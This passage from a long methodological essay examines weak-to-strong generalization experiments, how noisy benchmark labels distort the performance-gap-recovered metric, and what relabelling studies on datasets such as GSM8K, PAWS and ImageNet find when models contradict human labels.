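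| Models and test | Supervisor | Best student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.8% | 81.5% | 80.36% | 120.5% |
| Llama 3, MATH (harder problems) | 23.8% | 35.2% | 33.2% | 121.3% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.36% | 72.94% | 75.66% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 126.8% |

The students' leads over their ceilings are small. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, the Llama student got 15 more right than its ceiling. Chance alone would typically move a single score of that kind by about 1.1 points, which is almost the whole lead. The main MATH test had only 500 problems, and with the DeepSeek models, each additional correct answer raises PGR by 2.4 points. When Shi and colleagues repeated the DeepSeek test on about 5,000 problems, the best student's PGR fell from 127% to 107%. Of the 13 training settings they compared on both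 tests, seven had a PGR above 100% on the small test and three did on the large one. They conclude that the small test is reliable enough, which seems too favorable given how much the results changed.

The published figures are also the best of many. For Llama on GSM8K, Shi and colleagues list PGRs from 60% to 120.5% for 24 combinations of filter settings and highlight the highest. Choosing a setting by its test score favours lucky runs. Still, 10 of the 16 combinations that used both stages exceeded 100%, so one lucky setting cannot explain the result. A ceiling model that was poorly trained or scored low by chance could explain it, because all these PGRs use the same ceiling score. Shi and colleagues list only one such score for each pair of models and dataset.

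Another difference is that the student learned from filtered solutions written by models, while the ceiling learned from the golden labels. The form of a solution can matter a lot in this setting. On GSM8K, the ceiling scored 80.36% after training on worked solutions and 30.93% after training on bare answers. Model-written reasoning may be easier for a model to learn from, even if every golden answer is right. A fairer ceiling would train on model-written solutions that reach the golden answer.

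Shi and colleagues also tried their method on SciQ, where the labels are yes/no verdicts with no reasoning to imitate. PGR was 66% for one student and 61% for another. This fits the idea that the form of the solutions produced the high PGRs in mathematics, although the models also differed. Shi and colleagues do not report checking the golden labels for errors, so none of the experiments shows whether any student avoided errors in those labels.

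### Training a model on its own labels

An experiment without a weak supervisor gives better evidence that human training labels can hold a model back. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model label the training items itself, then trained the model on those labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that fit together:

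score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

The first part measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can predict each label from all the other labelled items. The second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without this penalty, giving every item the same label could score well, because such labels are easy to predict. The weight α balances the two parts.

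The search uses no human labels and usually starts with eight random ones. At each step it picks an item, gives it the label the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck.

Wen and colleagues compared this with training on reference labels and on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chat model. The students were Llama models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

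| Task | What the model decides | Reference labels for training | Accuracy with reference labels | With GPT-4o's labels | With its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | whether a worked solution is correct | gold | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | whether an answer is true, on topics with common misconceptions | gold | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | which of two replies is more helpful and harmless | one annotator per item | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
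| Author gender | which of two blog posts a man wrote | authors' own reports | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On Alpaca, the model trained on its own labels beat the one trained on human labels. Each human training label came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. Voting removes many individual mistakes and quirks, so a model could score higher on the test by avoiding errors in the training labels. With the human-trained model as the ceiling and 50%, roughly the untrained model's score, as the floor, the self-trained model would have recovered 116% of the gap.

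The lead is modest, about 23 of the 933 test pairs. Wen and colleagues report a spread of 0.6 to 0.7 points over three training runs, but this excludes the uncertainty from using one particular set of test pairs, about 1.5 points for a single score. The comparison also lacks a model trained on four-person votes, which might have matched or beaten the self-trained one. And four annotators can share a habit, such as preferring longer replies. The result is therefore evidence that the model avoided some individual annotators' errors, but it provides little evidence about mistakes most annotators make.

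A further test qualifies the idea that random errors are nearly harmless. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as the model's own labels. Llama models did substantially worse with these labels as examples in their prompts than with the self-made ones. A prompt has room for relatively few examples (160 on Alpaca), so random errors have little chance to average out. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model's own labels work better because they match how the model already understands the task.

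The author-gender task could show a model outperforming human annotators because its gold labels did not depend on human judgement of the items. Each pair contained one blog post by a man and one by a woman, labelled from the bloggers' own reports of their gender. Five recruited annotators reached 60% on a sample of 100 test pairs, while the self-trained model reached about 80%. If the annotators' guesses had been the gold labels, a model that was always right would have scored 60%. A model that was right 80% of the time would have scored about 56%, assuming its errors were unrelated to theirs, and would have looked worse than the annotators despite being more accurate.

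Wen and colleagues also built a task on which the method had to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and labelled whichever poem in a pair mentioned "sun" as the better one. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and its self-made labels did no better than chance. Such an arbitrary preference can be learned only from the person's labels, so a model that disagrees with them has not found a better answer.

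Good human labels can still give better results than a model's own labels. In experiments by Wen and colleagues with 5,000 comparisons and human labels of the quality that Anthropic uses for its commercial models, a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet did better on average with the human labels than with its own. The weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better with its own. Anthropic's original summary of the work reported only that self-made labels did better, in an experiment with a still older model, Claude 3 Haiku.

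The amount of training data also matters. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues repeated the comparisons with simpler methods in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026). When they increased the training set from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, models trained on gold labels improved more than self-trained models, which no longer matched them. They think the larger runs taught the models something new instead of only bringing out what the models already knew. A ceiling can therefore be easy to match because it was trained on only 2,000 items.

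They also found that prompts containing examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Much of what a model gains from labelled examples may therefore not depend on whether the labels are correct.

A model's own labels can be consistently wrong, too. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave models political statements and asked whether they were factually correct. Most of the methods tested sorted the statements by political leaning instead, because that was the more prominent feature. Instead of ICM, the researchers used a related method that takes less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work. Self-made labels could similarly reproduce a common human misconception if it is prominent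 enough in the model.

### Other choices for the top of the scale

If the usual ceiling has learned the annotators' errors, researchers could use something else as the top of the scale. The table below gives the PGR for several choices, with the same student and supervisor from the invented example throughout.

| Top of the scale | PGR on original test labels | PGR on corrected test labels |
|---|---|---|
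| Ceiling trained on original labels | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Ceiling trained on corrected labels | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Whichever of these two ceilings scores higher | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| A perfect score of 1 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

A ceiling trained on adjudicated labels, which people have carefully rechecked, comes closest to showing what the strong model can learn from correct labels. But it needs a test set of the same quality. The original test labels mark some of this ceiling's correct answers as wrong, which lowers its score and inflates PGR to 0.70. Correcting only the test labels inflates PGR more, to 0.91, because the student is then compared with a ceiling that learned the annotators' mistakes. Test sets are smaller and cheaper to recheck than training sets, so researchers may well correct only the test labels. A PGR near 1, like the 0.97 that automated researchers reached on chat preferences, may then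 reflect the quality of the ceiling as much as that of the student.

Training several strong models and using the best score as the ceiling guards against a model that trained badly. Adding models can raise the ceiling but never lower it, so PGR falls or stays the same, and it cannot exceed 1 if the student is among them. But the best of several scores is partly luck. If the scores of ten equally good models have independent random errors of about one point, the highest will beat their average by about 1.5 points. A student halfway up a 10-point gap would then have a PGR of 0.43 instead of 0.5. Choosing the best model on a separate set of items removes this bias, but if the labels on those items contain the annotators' errors, the choice will still favour a model that repeats them.

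*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) combines models differently, by proposing an upper limit that counts an item as correct if either the supervisor or the ceiling got it right. In 180 training runs on 15 of the 2023 language tasks, the supervisor averaged 79.2%, the student 82.5% and the ceiling 86.3%. The proposed limit is 89.2%, which lowers the PGR calculated from these averages from 46% to 33%. The student was right on 42.2% of the items that the supervisor got right and the ceiling got wrong, and the paper concludes that it must have learned these from the supervisor.

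That conclusion is too strong, because a second ceiling trained on gold labels would probably get some of the same items right through chance variation in training. The higher top is also hard to interpret on yes/no tasks, where one of the two models must match the gold label whenever the supervisor and the ceiling disagree. A supervisor that guessed at random would therefore supply half of the answers the ceiling had missed and raise the top to about 93%. And where the gold label is wrong, the ceiling may have answered a "missed" item correctly.

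A perfect score avoids the need for a ceiling model altogether. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, use this for tests of faults such as deception and flattery:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model before the new training, so the formula doesn't include a weak supervisor. A fixed top makes sense for faults like these, since the aim is for the model never to deceive anyone, regardless of how well another trained model does. It also prevents a weak ceiling from inflating the result. If the top were 1 and the baseline were still the weak supervisor, the Llama student that recovered 120.5% of the gap on GSM8K would have recovered 27%, and the one that recovered 121.3% on MATH would have recovered 15%.

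With noisy test labels, though, even a model that is always right cannot reach a perfect score. Fixing the top at 1 also removes PGR's protection against random test errors, because those errors change the models' scores but not the 1. Suppose the supervisor's true accuracy is 70% and the student's is 80%, so the student has closed a third of the gap to perfect accuracy. If 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, the two score 66% and 74%, and the student appears to have closed only 24% of the gap. Using 90% as the top would give one third again, but this requires knowing the error rate.

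Chen and colleagues check each candidate test by hand before using it, reading about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. This should catch a badly broken test, but if 5% of a test's labels were wrong, a random sample of 25 examples would still include none of them more than a quarter of the time.

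## Whether the score can separate a student's errors from its corrections

When a strong student contradicts a gold label, either the student or the label may be wrong. PGR goes down by the same amount in both cases. A researcher cannot tell which is wrong from PGR, or even from a complete list of the models' answers and the gold labels.

### Four outcomes on a yes/no item

Suppose a test item asks whether astronauts on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. The true answer is no, but an annotator who believes the popular story labels it "yes". A student that answers "no" has made a correction and loses a mark. A student that answers "yes" shares the annotator's error and gains one. With correctly labelled items included, there are four possible outcomes:

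| | Gold label is right | Gold label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student matches the gold label | Shared truth: student is right and gets the mark | Shared error: student is wrong and gets the mark |
| Student contradicts the gold label | Student error: student is wrong and gets no mark | Correction: student is right and gets no mark |

Researchers can see whether a student's answer matches the gold label, but not whether the answer is correct. The student's score counts every match, including those where the student and the label are both wrong. Its true accuracy is the share of items where both are right, plus the share where the student is right and the label is wrong.

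A model that learned from flawed judgements may still correct some of them. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) cites a 1970 finding that a simple statistical model trained to mimic experts' predictions could predict better than the experts.

### Three worlds with the same PGR

The argument that PGR cannot separate errors from corrections has two premises:

1. PGR depends only on three numbers, the rates at which the supervisor, student and ceiling match the gold labels.
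2. The same three rates can occur with different divisions of the student's disagreements into errors and corrections.

It follows that PGR does not determine the division. Premise 1 is just the definition of PGR. Premise 2 needs only an example.

Take a test of 1,000 yes/no items on which the weak supervisor matches the gold label 700 times, the student 800 times and the ceiling 900 times. PGR is 100/200 = 0.5. These scores could come from any of three worlds:

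- **World A:** every gold label is right.
- **World B:** 100 gold labels are wrong. The student corrects all of them, the ceiling repeats all of them, and the supervisor repeats half.
- **World C:** 100 gold labels are wrong, and all three models repeat all of them.

| | Supervisor's right answers | Student's right answers | Ceiling's right answers | True PGR | Student's 200 disagreements with gold |
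|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 700 | 800 | 900 | 0.5 | 200 errors |
| World B | 700 | 900 | 800 | 2 | 100 errors, 100 corrections |
| World C | 600 | 700 | 800 | 0.5 | 200 errors |

In World B, all of the student's 800 matches are on correctly labelled items, and it also has 100 corrections, so it is right 900 times. The ceiling matches gold 900 times, but 100 of those matches are shared errors, so it is right only 800 times. The supervisor has 50 corrections and 50 shared errors, so it is right as often as it matches gold. The student is therefore the most accurate of the three models, and its improvement over the supervisor is twice the ceiling's.

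In World C, PGR is correct even though every score is 100 marks too high. The student made 300 mistakes, but the test shows only 200 of them. A correct PGR therefore doesn't mean that the models are as accurate as their scores suggest.

A different formula using the same data would not help. The same item-by-item answers and gold labels can occur in all three worlds, so any statistic calculated from them would be the same in each. The student contradicts gold on 200 items and the ceiling does so on only 100, so on at least 100 items the student contradicts gold and the ceiling matches it. If the supervisor matches gold on half of 100 such items, they can be the wrongly labelled ones in World B. The three models contradict gold 600 times in total, so on at least 400 items none of them does. Any 100 of those can be the wrongly labelled items in World C.

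*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) studies what logic alone can rule out from such records. If a classifier answers "a" four times and "b" six times on a ten-item test, the possible combinations of answer-key totals and correct counts fall from 286 to 35, which still range from all wrong to all right. Two test takers who disagree cannot both be perfect, but no evaluation can be excluded when they agree completely.

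When the student and the gold label disagree on a yes/no item, exactly one of them is wrong. The 200 disagreements therefore imply at least 200 errors between the student and the gold labels, but they don't determine how many are the student's. In World A the student makes 200 errors and the gold labels contain none, in World B each has 100, and in World C the student makes 300 and the gold labels contain 100.

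### What a limit on the gold error rate can settle

Researchers often know something about the quality of their labels. They may have good reason to think that at most 2% are wrong, which would exclude Worlds B and C.

Wrong labels can shift a model's score by at most e, the gold error rate. They can shift the gap between two models by up to 2e, because a wrong label can mark one model's correct answer wrong and the other's incorrect answer right. If one model leads another by more than 2e, it is the better model on that test.

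For models that score 70%, 80% and 90%, different limits on e give these ranges:

| Gold labels wrong, at most | Student's true accuracy | True PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79–81% | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 2% | 78–82% | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 5% | 75–85% | 0 to 1 |
| 10% | 70–90% | no limit |

If at most 2% of the labels are wrong, the student has clearly improved on its supervisor and fallen short of the ceiling, though its PGR remains quite uncertain. If up to 5% are wrong, the student may have recovered none of the gap or all of it. If up to 10% are wrong, the supervisor and ceiling could be equally accurate, in which case there is no gap to recover and PGR is undefined.

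The limit on e has to come from something other than high agreement between annotators. Xu and colleagues prove that agreement sets an upper limit on annotators' accuracy, provided that one annotator being right does not make another less likely to be right. Under that condition, two equally accurate annotators who agree on 81% of items can each be right on at most 90%, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. At least 10% of each annotator's labels are therefore wrong. Agreement sets no upper limit on their errors, because two annotators who share a false belief, such as the story about the Great Wall, will agree on the wrong label.

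Xu and colleagues also show when a model's agreement with human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy. Where the human label is wrong, the model must give the true answer more often than it gives any particular wrong answer. On a yes/no task, this means correcting more than half of the wrong labels. The student in World B does this, but the ceiling does not.

Even if all three models met it, PGR could still be too high or too low, because it subtracts the supervisor's score from both of the others. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and the measured accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling model are 70%, 80% and 90%, which gives a PGR of 0.5. If the supervisor corrects all of the wrong labels and the other two models correct barely half, the true accuracies are about 75%, 80% and 90%, and the true PGR is 0.33. If instead the student corrects them all and the other two correct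 barely half, the true accuracies are about 70%, 85% and 90%, and the true PGR is 0.75.

### The ImageNet experiment

A realistic limit can settle very little, as an experiment by Burns and colleagues shows. They used AlexNet to supervise newer vision models called DINO, which had learned from photographs without any labels. They trained two linear probes on 40,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, one with AlexNet's labels (the student) and one with the gold labels (the ceiling), and tested on the remaining 10,000. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the student 60.7% and the ceiling 63.7%, for a PGR of about 58%.

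Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) have since relabelled the whole validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. By Guo's count from their data, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. If the 10,000 test images are typical, about 1,110 of them have a wrong label. The student leads AlexNet by 410 images, and the ceiling leads it by 710.

Each wrong label can change a lead by two, so 205 of them could cancel the student's lead if they were all on images where the student repeated the wrong label and AlexNet gave the true answer. In the same way, 355 could cancel the ceiling's lead. Both numbers are well below 1,110, so the limit does not establish that the student beat its supervisor. A lead would have to exceed 22.2 points to be certain, and even the ceiling for Burns and colleagues' larger DINO model was only 18.3 points above AlexNet.

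ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a fifth outcome is possible besides the four in the table. If a photograph of a wolf has the label "husky" and the student answers "coyote", the student has contradicted a wrong label without correcting it. Volkov and colleagues found that 3.8% of the images contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes, so the student cannot correct their labels. These images lower the student's highest possible accuracy from about 72% to about 68%, but its lowest is still about 50%.

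These extremes are unlikely, because they require the models to treat wrong labels in opposite ways. But much smaller differences also change PGR a great deal. Suppose that on the wrongly labelled images AlexNet gives the true answer 35% of the time and repeats the wrong label 35% of the time, so that its score is accurate. The other two models might behave in either of these ways:

| On wrongly labelled images | Student's true accuracy | Ceiling's true accuracy | True PGR |
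|---|---|---|---|
| Student: 40% true answers, 30% repeats. Ceiling: 30% true answers, 40% repeats | 61.8% | 62.6% | 87% |
| Student: 30% true answers, 40% repeats. Ceiling: 40% true answers, 30% repeats | 59.6% | 64.8% | 36% |

The experiment's design gives some reason to favour the first row. The ceiling trained on labels from the validation set, so it had the best chance to learn labelling habits that also affect the test labels. AlexNet had learned from ImageNet's separate training set, and the student saw only AlexNet's labels. If the ceiling picked up such habits, the published PGR is too low. However, the three published accuracies fit the second row equally well, and choosing between the rows would require the models' answers on the relabelled images.

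Shifts of this size do happen. When Volkov and colleagues rescored ten other models with their new labels, which accept any of the objects in a picture, the scores rose by between 0.05 and 6.09 points. The smallest and largest increases differ by nearly as much as the 7.1-point gap between AlexNet and the ceiling. However, the smallest was for a model trained on ImageNet labels and the largest for a general-purpose model that handles both text and images, so the changes for AlexNet and the two probes may differ less.

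### What agreement with the weak supervisor adds

PGR does not measure how often the student gives the same answer as its supervisor, although researchers can easily measure this. When the student disagrees with the gold label, comparing its answer with the supervisor's may well show whether it copied its supervisor or used its own judgement, but not whether it was right.

If the student and supervisor both contradict the gold label, the student may have copied a mistake, or the two may be right and the annotator wrong. If the student contradicts both the gold label and the supervisor, it may have made its own mistake, or it may have avoided a recurring annotator error that the supervisor learned from its gold training labels. World B contains both kinds of correction, since the student and supervisor agree on 50 of the corrections and disagree on the other 50.

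Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and that the confidence loss reduced copying further. But they counted any answer that contradicts the gold label as a mistake. When the gold label is wrong and the supervisor is right, a student that agrees with its supervisor is counted as copying a mistake even though its answer is correct.

In a handful of settings with the confidence loss, the student agreed with gold labels, which it had never seen, more often than with its supervisor's labels, the kind it trained on. This is good evidence that the student learned something other than the supervisor's habits. It may have learned the task itself, possibly along with misconceptions that annotators share with the people who wrote its pretraining text.

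The theory of weak-to-strong training leaves the same uncertainty. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that on a classification task, the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most an amount that grows with the square root of their disagreement. The student's error may be lower or higher, so more disagreement allows both larger improvements and larger declines. For regression, where a model predicts a quantity, the paper proves that the student improves by at least the size of the disagreement, but this result needs extra assumptions, including one about the models' confidence.

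Statisticians can sometimes work out how often each of several labellers is wrong without knowing any true answers. If the labellers make mistakes independently, any agreement beyond chance must arise because their labels depend on the true answer. *InstanT* (2023) gives a theorem that three informative noisy labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify the pattern of errors. A weak-to-strong experiment has four labels per item, counting the gold label and the three models' answers.

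However, these four are far from independent, because the supervisor and ceiling learned from gold labels and the student learned from the supervisor. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023), which covers items that can have several labels at once, proves that three noisy labels are no longer enough when two of them are still related given the true answer.

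Assuming independence can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose every gold label is right, the student is 80% accurate and the supervisor 70%, and each does equally well on "yes" and "no" items. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 62% of items. Suppose they instead agree on 75% because the student has copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. Someone who assumed independence would take the extra agreement as evidence that both were right more often than the gold labels indicated, and would conclude that about 15% of the gold labels were wrong.

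Errors are also harder to identify when the chance of a wrong label varies from item to item, as it does when annotators struggle with sarcasm or unfamiliar animals. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* that the error rates then cannot be identified without a further assumption, and they assume that similar items have similar error rates. This is plausible for many tasks, but it has to be justified for each dataset because the labels alone cannot confirm it.

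### What the student's confidence adds

Models also produce probabilities, and a student that disagrees with a label at 97% confidence seems more likely to be right than one that disagrees at 55%. Suppose that in the 1,000-item example, the student is 97% confident on 700 items and matches the gold label on 600 of them. On the other 300 items, it is 67% confident and matches the gold label on 200.

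If the student's confidence is well calibrated, meaning it is right on 97% of the items where it is 97% confident, it should make about 21 mistakes on the first 700 items. It contradicts gold on 100 of them, so at least about 79 of those contradictions must be corrections. On the other 300 items, it should make about 99 mistakes, so nearly all of the 100 contradictions there could be errors. This is close to World B, and almost all of the missing information came from the student's confidence.

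But in World A, the same student is overconfident. All 100 of its confident contradictions are errors, and it is right on only 86% of the items where it is 97% confident. The usual way to check calibration is to compare a model's confidence with how often it matches gold. Here that check gives 86% in both worlds, so an overconfident student looks the same as a well-calibrated one that is correcting bad labels. Telling them apart requires checking calibration on items whose true answers are known from a source other than the gold labels.

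The confidence of models trained on gold labels can also help identify wrong labels. *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that when a classifier trained on noisy labels has low confidence in an item's label, that label is likely to be wrong. For example, if annotators click the wrong button at random 10% of the time, a model that has learned this pattern well will assign a clearly favourable review a 90% probability of being labelled "positive" and a 10% probability of being labelled "negative". A "negative" label on that review is therefore almost certainly a mistake.

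When annotation errors are systematic, the same method can flag correct labels as errors. Suppose annotators mark 80% of sarcastic reviews as praise. A model that has learned this pattern will give "positive" a probability of 80% for such a review, so the method would flag the 20% of labels that are correct and miss the wrong ones. A researcher who replaced the flagged labels would make the test less accurate and raise the scores of models that make the same error as the annotators.

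The student did not train on gold labels, so it may be less affected by annotators' habits, but its confidence still depends on its training. Yao and colleagues prove a limit on how much the student's calibration error can differ from the supervisor's, and this limit shrinks as the student's predictions approach the supervisor's. On a yes/no task, the limit is about 10 percentage points if the average divergence between their predictions is 0.01, and about 22 points if it is 0.05. So a student that closely copies a badly calibrated supervisor will also be badly calibrated, while one that departs from it may be better or worse. In Yao and colleagues' experiments with small language models, larger students tended to be less well calibrated, as judged by human preference labels.

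Training can also raise confidence directly, as the confidence loss does whether or not the student's guesses are right. High confidence after such training is therefore weaker evidence of a correction than the same confidence without it.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a separate function on the model's internal activations to decide which weak labels to trust, and they expect this to be more reliable than using output confidence. Such a signal might separate corrections from errors better, but someone would still have to show that it follows the true answers on items where these differ from the gold labels.

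Confidence can still help decide which labels to recheck. If the student in the example confidently contradicts 100 labels, rechecking even 20 of them at random would reveal what the scores cannot, whether this is World A or World B, because all 20 contradictions would be errors in one world and corrections in the other. This works only if the people rechecking the labels do not share the original annotators' misconceptions.

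## What relabelling studies find when models and human labels disagree

Several research teams have rechecked human labels that models contradicted. In the language datasets below, between about a quarter and three fifths of the disputed labels turned out to be wrong. Most of the models were general-purpose language models working from a written prompt, and none was a student in a weak-to-strong experiment, so their mistakes may differ from those that a student learns from its supervisor.

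### How often a disputed label is wrong

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) studied labels for factual consistency, which record whether a source text supports a second text. They sampled 160 items from each of four datasets. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, then leading models from OpenAI and Google, answered each item under four differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities. One source describes Hillary Clinton as the 2016 Democratic nominee for president, and the second text is "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent", but the models gave "consistent" a probability of 98%.

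When the models' joint answer contradicted the label, two of the paper's authors judged the item separately, without seeing the label or the models' answer. They then discussed the items they disagreed on.

| Dataset | Second text | Labels the models contradicted | Labels found wrong | Share of contradictions that were corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | generated summary | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
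| BEGIN | chatbot reply | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | claim checked against Wikipedia | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | reworded sentence | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Because these are yes/no labels, the models were right whenever they disagreed with a wrong label. Across all four datasets, they were right in about 84 of 182 disputes, or 46%. The samples are small (VitaminC's share comes from only 28 disputes), but the difference between BEGIN and PAWS is too large to attribute to chance.

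PAWS matters most here because it is also one of the 22 language tasks that Burns and colleagues used in 2023. The task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and many of the pairs share most of their words in a different order. Nahum and colleagues found 10 wrong labels in their 160 items (6.2%) and estimate that at least 3% of the whole dataset is mislabelled. At a 6.2% error rate, a lead of up to twice that, or about 12 points, could in principle come from the labels alone. Even so, the label was right in 26 of the 36 cases where models disagreed with it.

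In a study of newer models on a different task, reviewers changed a higher share of the labels that the models rejected. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) rechecked a benchmark in which a system must choose the dictionary meaning of a word in a given sentence. Other researchers had already corrected these labels once. Eight variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered all 4,917 items, and three professional lexicographers independently reviewed the 363 labels that at least six variants rejected. A meaning needed two of the three lexicographers' votes to be accepted. The lexicographers changed 211 labels (58%), upheld 96 (26%) and left 56 items without a usable answer (15%).

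Many of the corrections involve fine distinctions. For example, in a sentence about "the past week", the old label was "seven consecutive days starting on Sunday", and the lexicographers chose "any period of seven consecutive days". They did not see the old label or know which meaning a model preferred. However, the screen highlighted meanings that earlier annotators or models had found plausible, which may have influenced their choices.

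Even trained annotators can change many of their fresh labels when a model disagrees. Volkov and colleagues describe a test on difficult ImageNet photographs where GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, contradicted labels that their own annotators had just made. The annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to theirs in about half of the cases. They had seen the model's answer, so a blind review might give a lower figure.

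### Disputes without a clear winner

Some faulty test questions have no right answer. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures came from faults in the benchmark. But in the 14 text-only benchmarks, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions as badly written and changed the recorded answer on only 26.

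Relabellers removed 26 of 300 questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and corrected one answer. One of the faulty questions begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "the twenty stalls". A model that contradicts the recorded answer to such a question has neither made a clear mistake nor corrected one. If the whole test has the same share of bad questions, about 114 of its 1,319 questions are faulty, far more than the 15 by which the Llama student of Shi and colleagues beat its ceiling.

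ImageNet has similar cases. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) relabelled 625 of the 1,000 classes and found that about 5% of the images had no correct ImageNet label. Volkov and colleagues later found a similar share, 3.8%, in the full validation set.

Relabellers also disagree with each other. Guo compared the labels of Volkov and colleagues with ReaL, a relabelling from 2020, and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. The original label is wrong for 11.1% of images according to Volkov and colleagues, and for 15.7% according to ReaL. These figures imply that the original label is wrong under both relabellings for only about 6.4% of images. On the 14% where they differ, the same model answer can be a correction under one relabelling and an error under the other.

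Some of the difference comes from method. ReaL's raters accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed, while Volkov and colleagues' annotators labelled the noticeable objects from scratch and revised unclear class definitions. Some images also cannot be labelled correctly from the picture alone. The team changed one snake's label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a near-identical species, and confirmed the change by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

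The choice of reviewers can matter even more. Nahum and colleagues also paid three crowd workers to judge each of 400 items from the same four datasets. The workers agreed with one another little more than chance would predict. Of the items that all three called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and final labels. Nahum and colleagues did much better when they reviewed items themselves, but they agreed on only 75.7% of them before discussion and 93.2% afterwards. In most of the changes, one reviewer had found a contradiction that the other had missed.

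### Confidence and shared failure as signs of a wrong label

A label is more likely to be wrong when a model contradicts it with high confidence. In Nahum and colleagues' study, when models contradicted a label with more than 95% confidence, the label was wrong over two thirds of the time. At lower confidence, a smaller share of the labels were wrong. The trend held for each of four models tested separately, but it was much flatter for Mistral, a small open model, than for Llama 3.

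Up to a third of the cases where a model most confidently contradicts the human label are still model errors. Even a well-calibrated model can have an error rate this high in these cases, because its few confident mistakes are concentrated there.

Nahum and colleagues repeated the test on SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries that both crowd workers and experts had already rated from 1 to 5. They used the crowd ratings as the labels and looked at cases where the models differed from those labels by more than one point. In these cases, the models' ratings were closer to the experts' than the crowd workers' were, at every level of confidence. Here no model had chosen which summaries the experts rated, but the crowd ratings were poor, which made them easy for the models to beat.

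Labels are also often wrong when many models all disagree with them. Guo took 66 image classifiers trained on ImageNet and selected the 1,892 validation images that they all got wrong. Of those with a clear new annotation, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could correctly name an object in the picture and still be marked wrong. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the classifier failures that researchers hope to find this way.

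Ranking images by the classifiers' average confidence in the original label worked almost as well. Among the same number of lowest-ranked images, 58% had a wrong label, and the two selections shared 77% of their images.

These rates do not apply to every hard test. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong, yet in Guo's check it had no more label errors than ImageNet itself. One annotator, who saw no model answers, found wrong labels on 14 of the 140 images they could decide (10%), but marked another 60 as unclear, so the true rate is uncertain. The rate is probably low because ImageNet-A's makers had people select clear pictures of single objects from those the classifier got wrong. The classifier's answers were also limited to 200 classes. Guo found that with this limit, a filter that keeps misclassified images lets fewer through but is no better at finding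 wrong labels.

ImageNet-A also shows that strong models can miss most of the wrong labels. Guo asked two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge the labels and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. This method found 68% of the wrong labels on ImageNet images that earlier classifiers had failed, but only one of the 14 wrong labels on ImageNet-A.

A model's confidence is a weaker sign of wrong labels when the model has trained on those labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), an image model was trained on photographs with noisy human labels. Early in training, the model's loss, which is high when it gives a label a low probability, separated wrong labels from right ones well. After 40 passes through the data, the model's predictions matched 99% of the wrong labels, and its loss no longer separated the two groups. A strong ceiling's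 confidence may therefore be of little use for finding errors in its own training labels.

### Right answers that are shared errors

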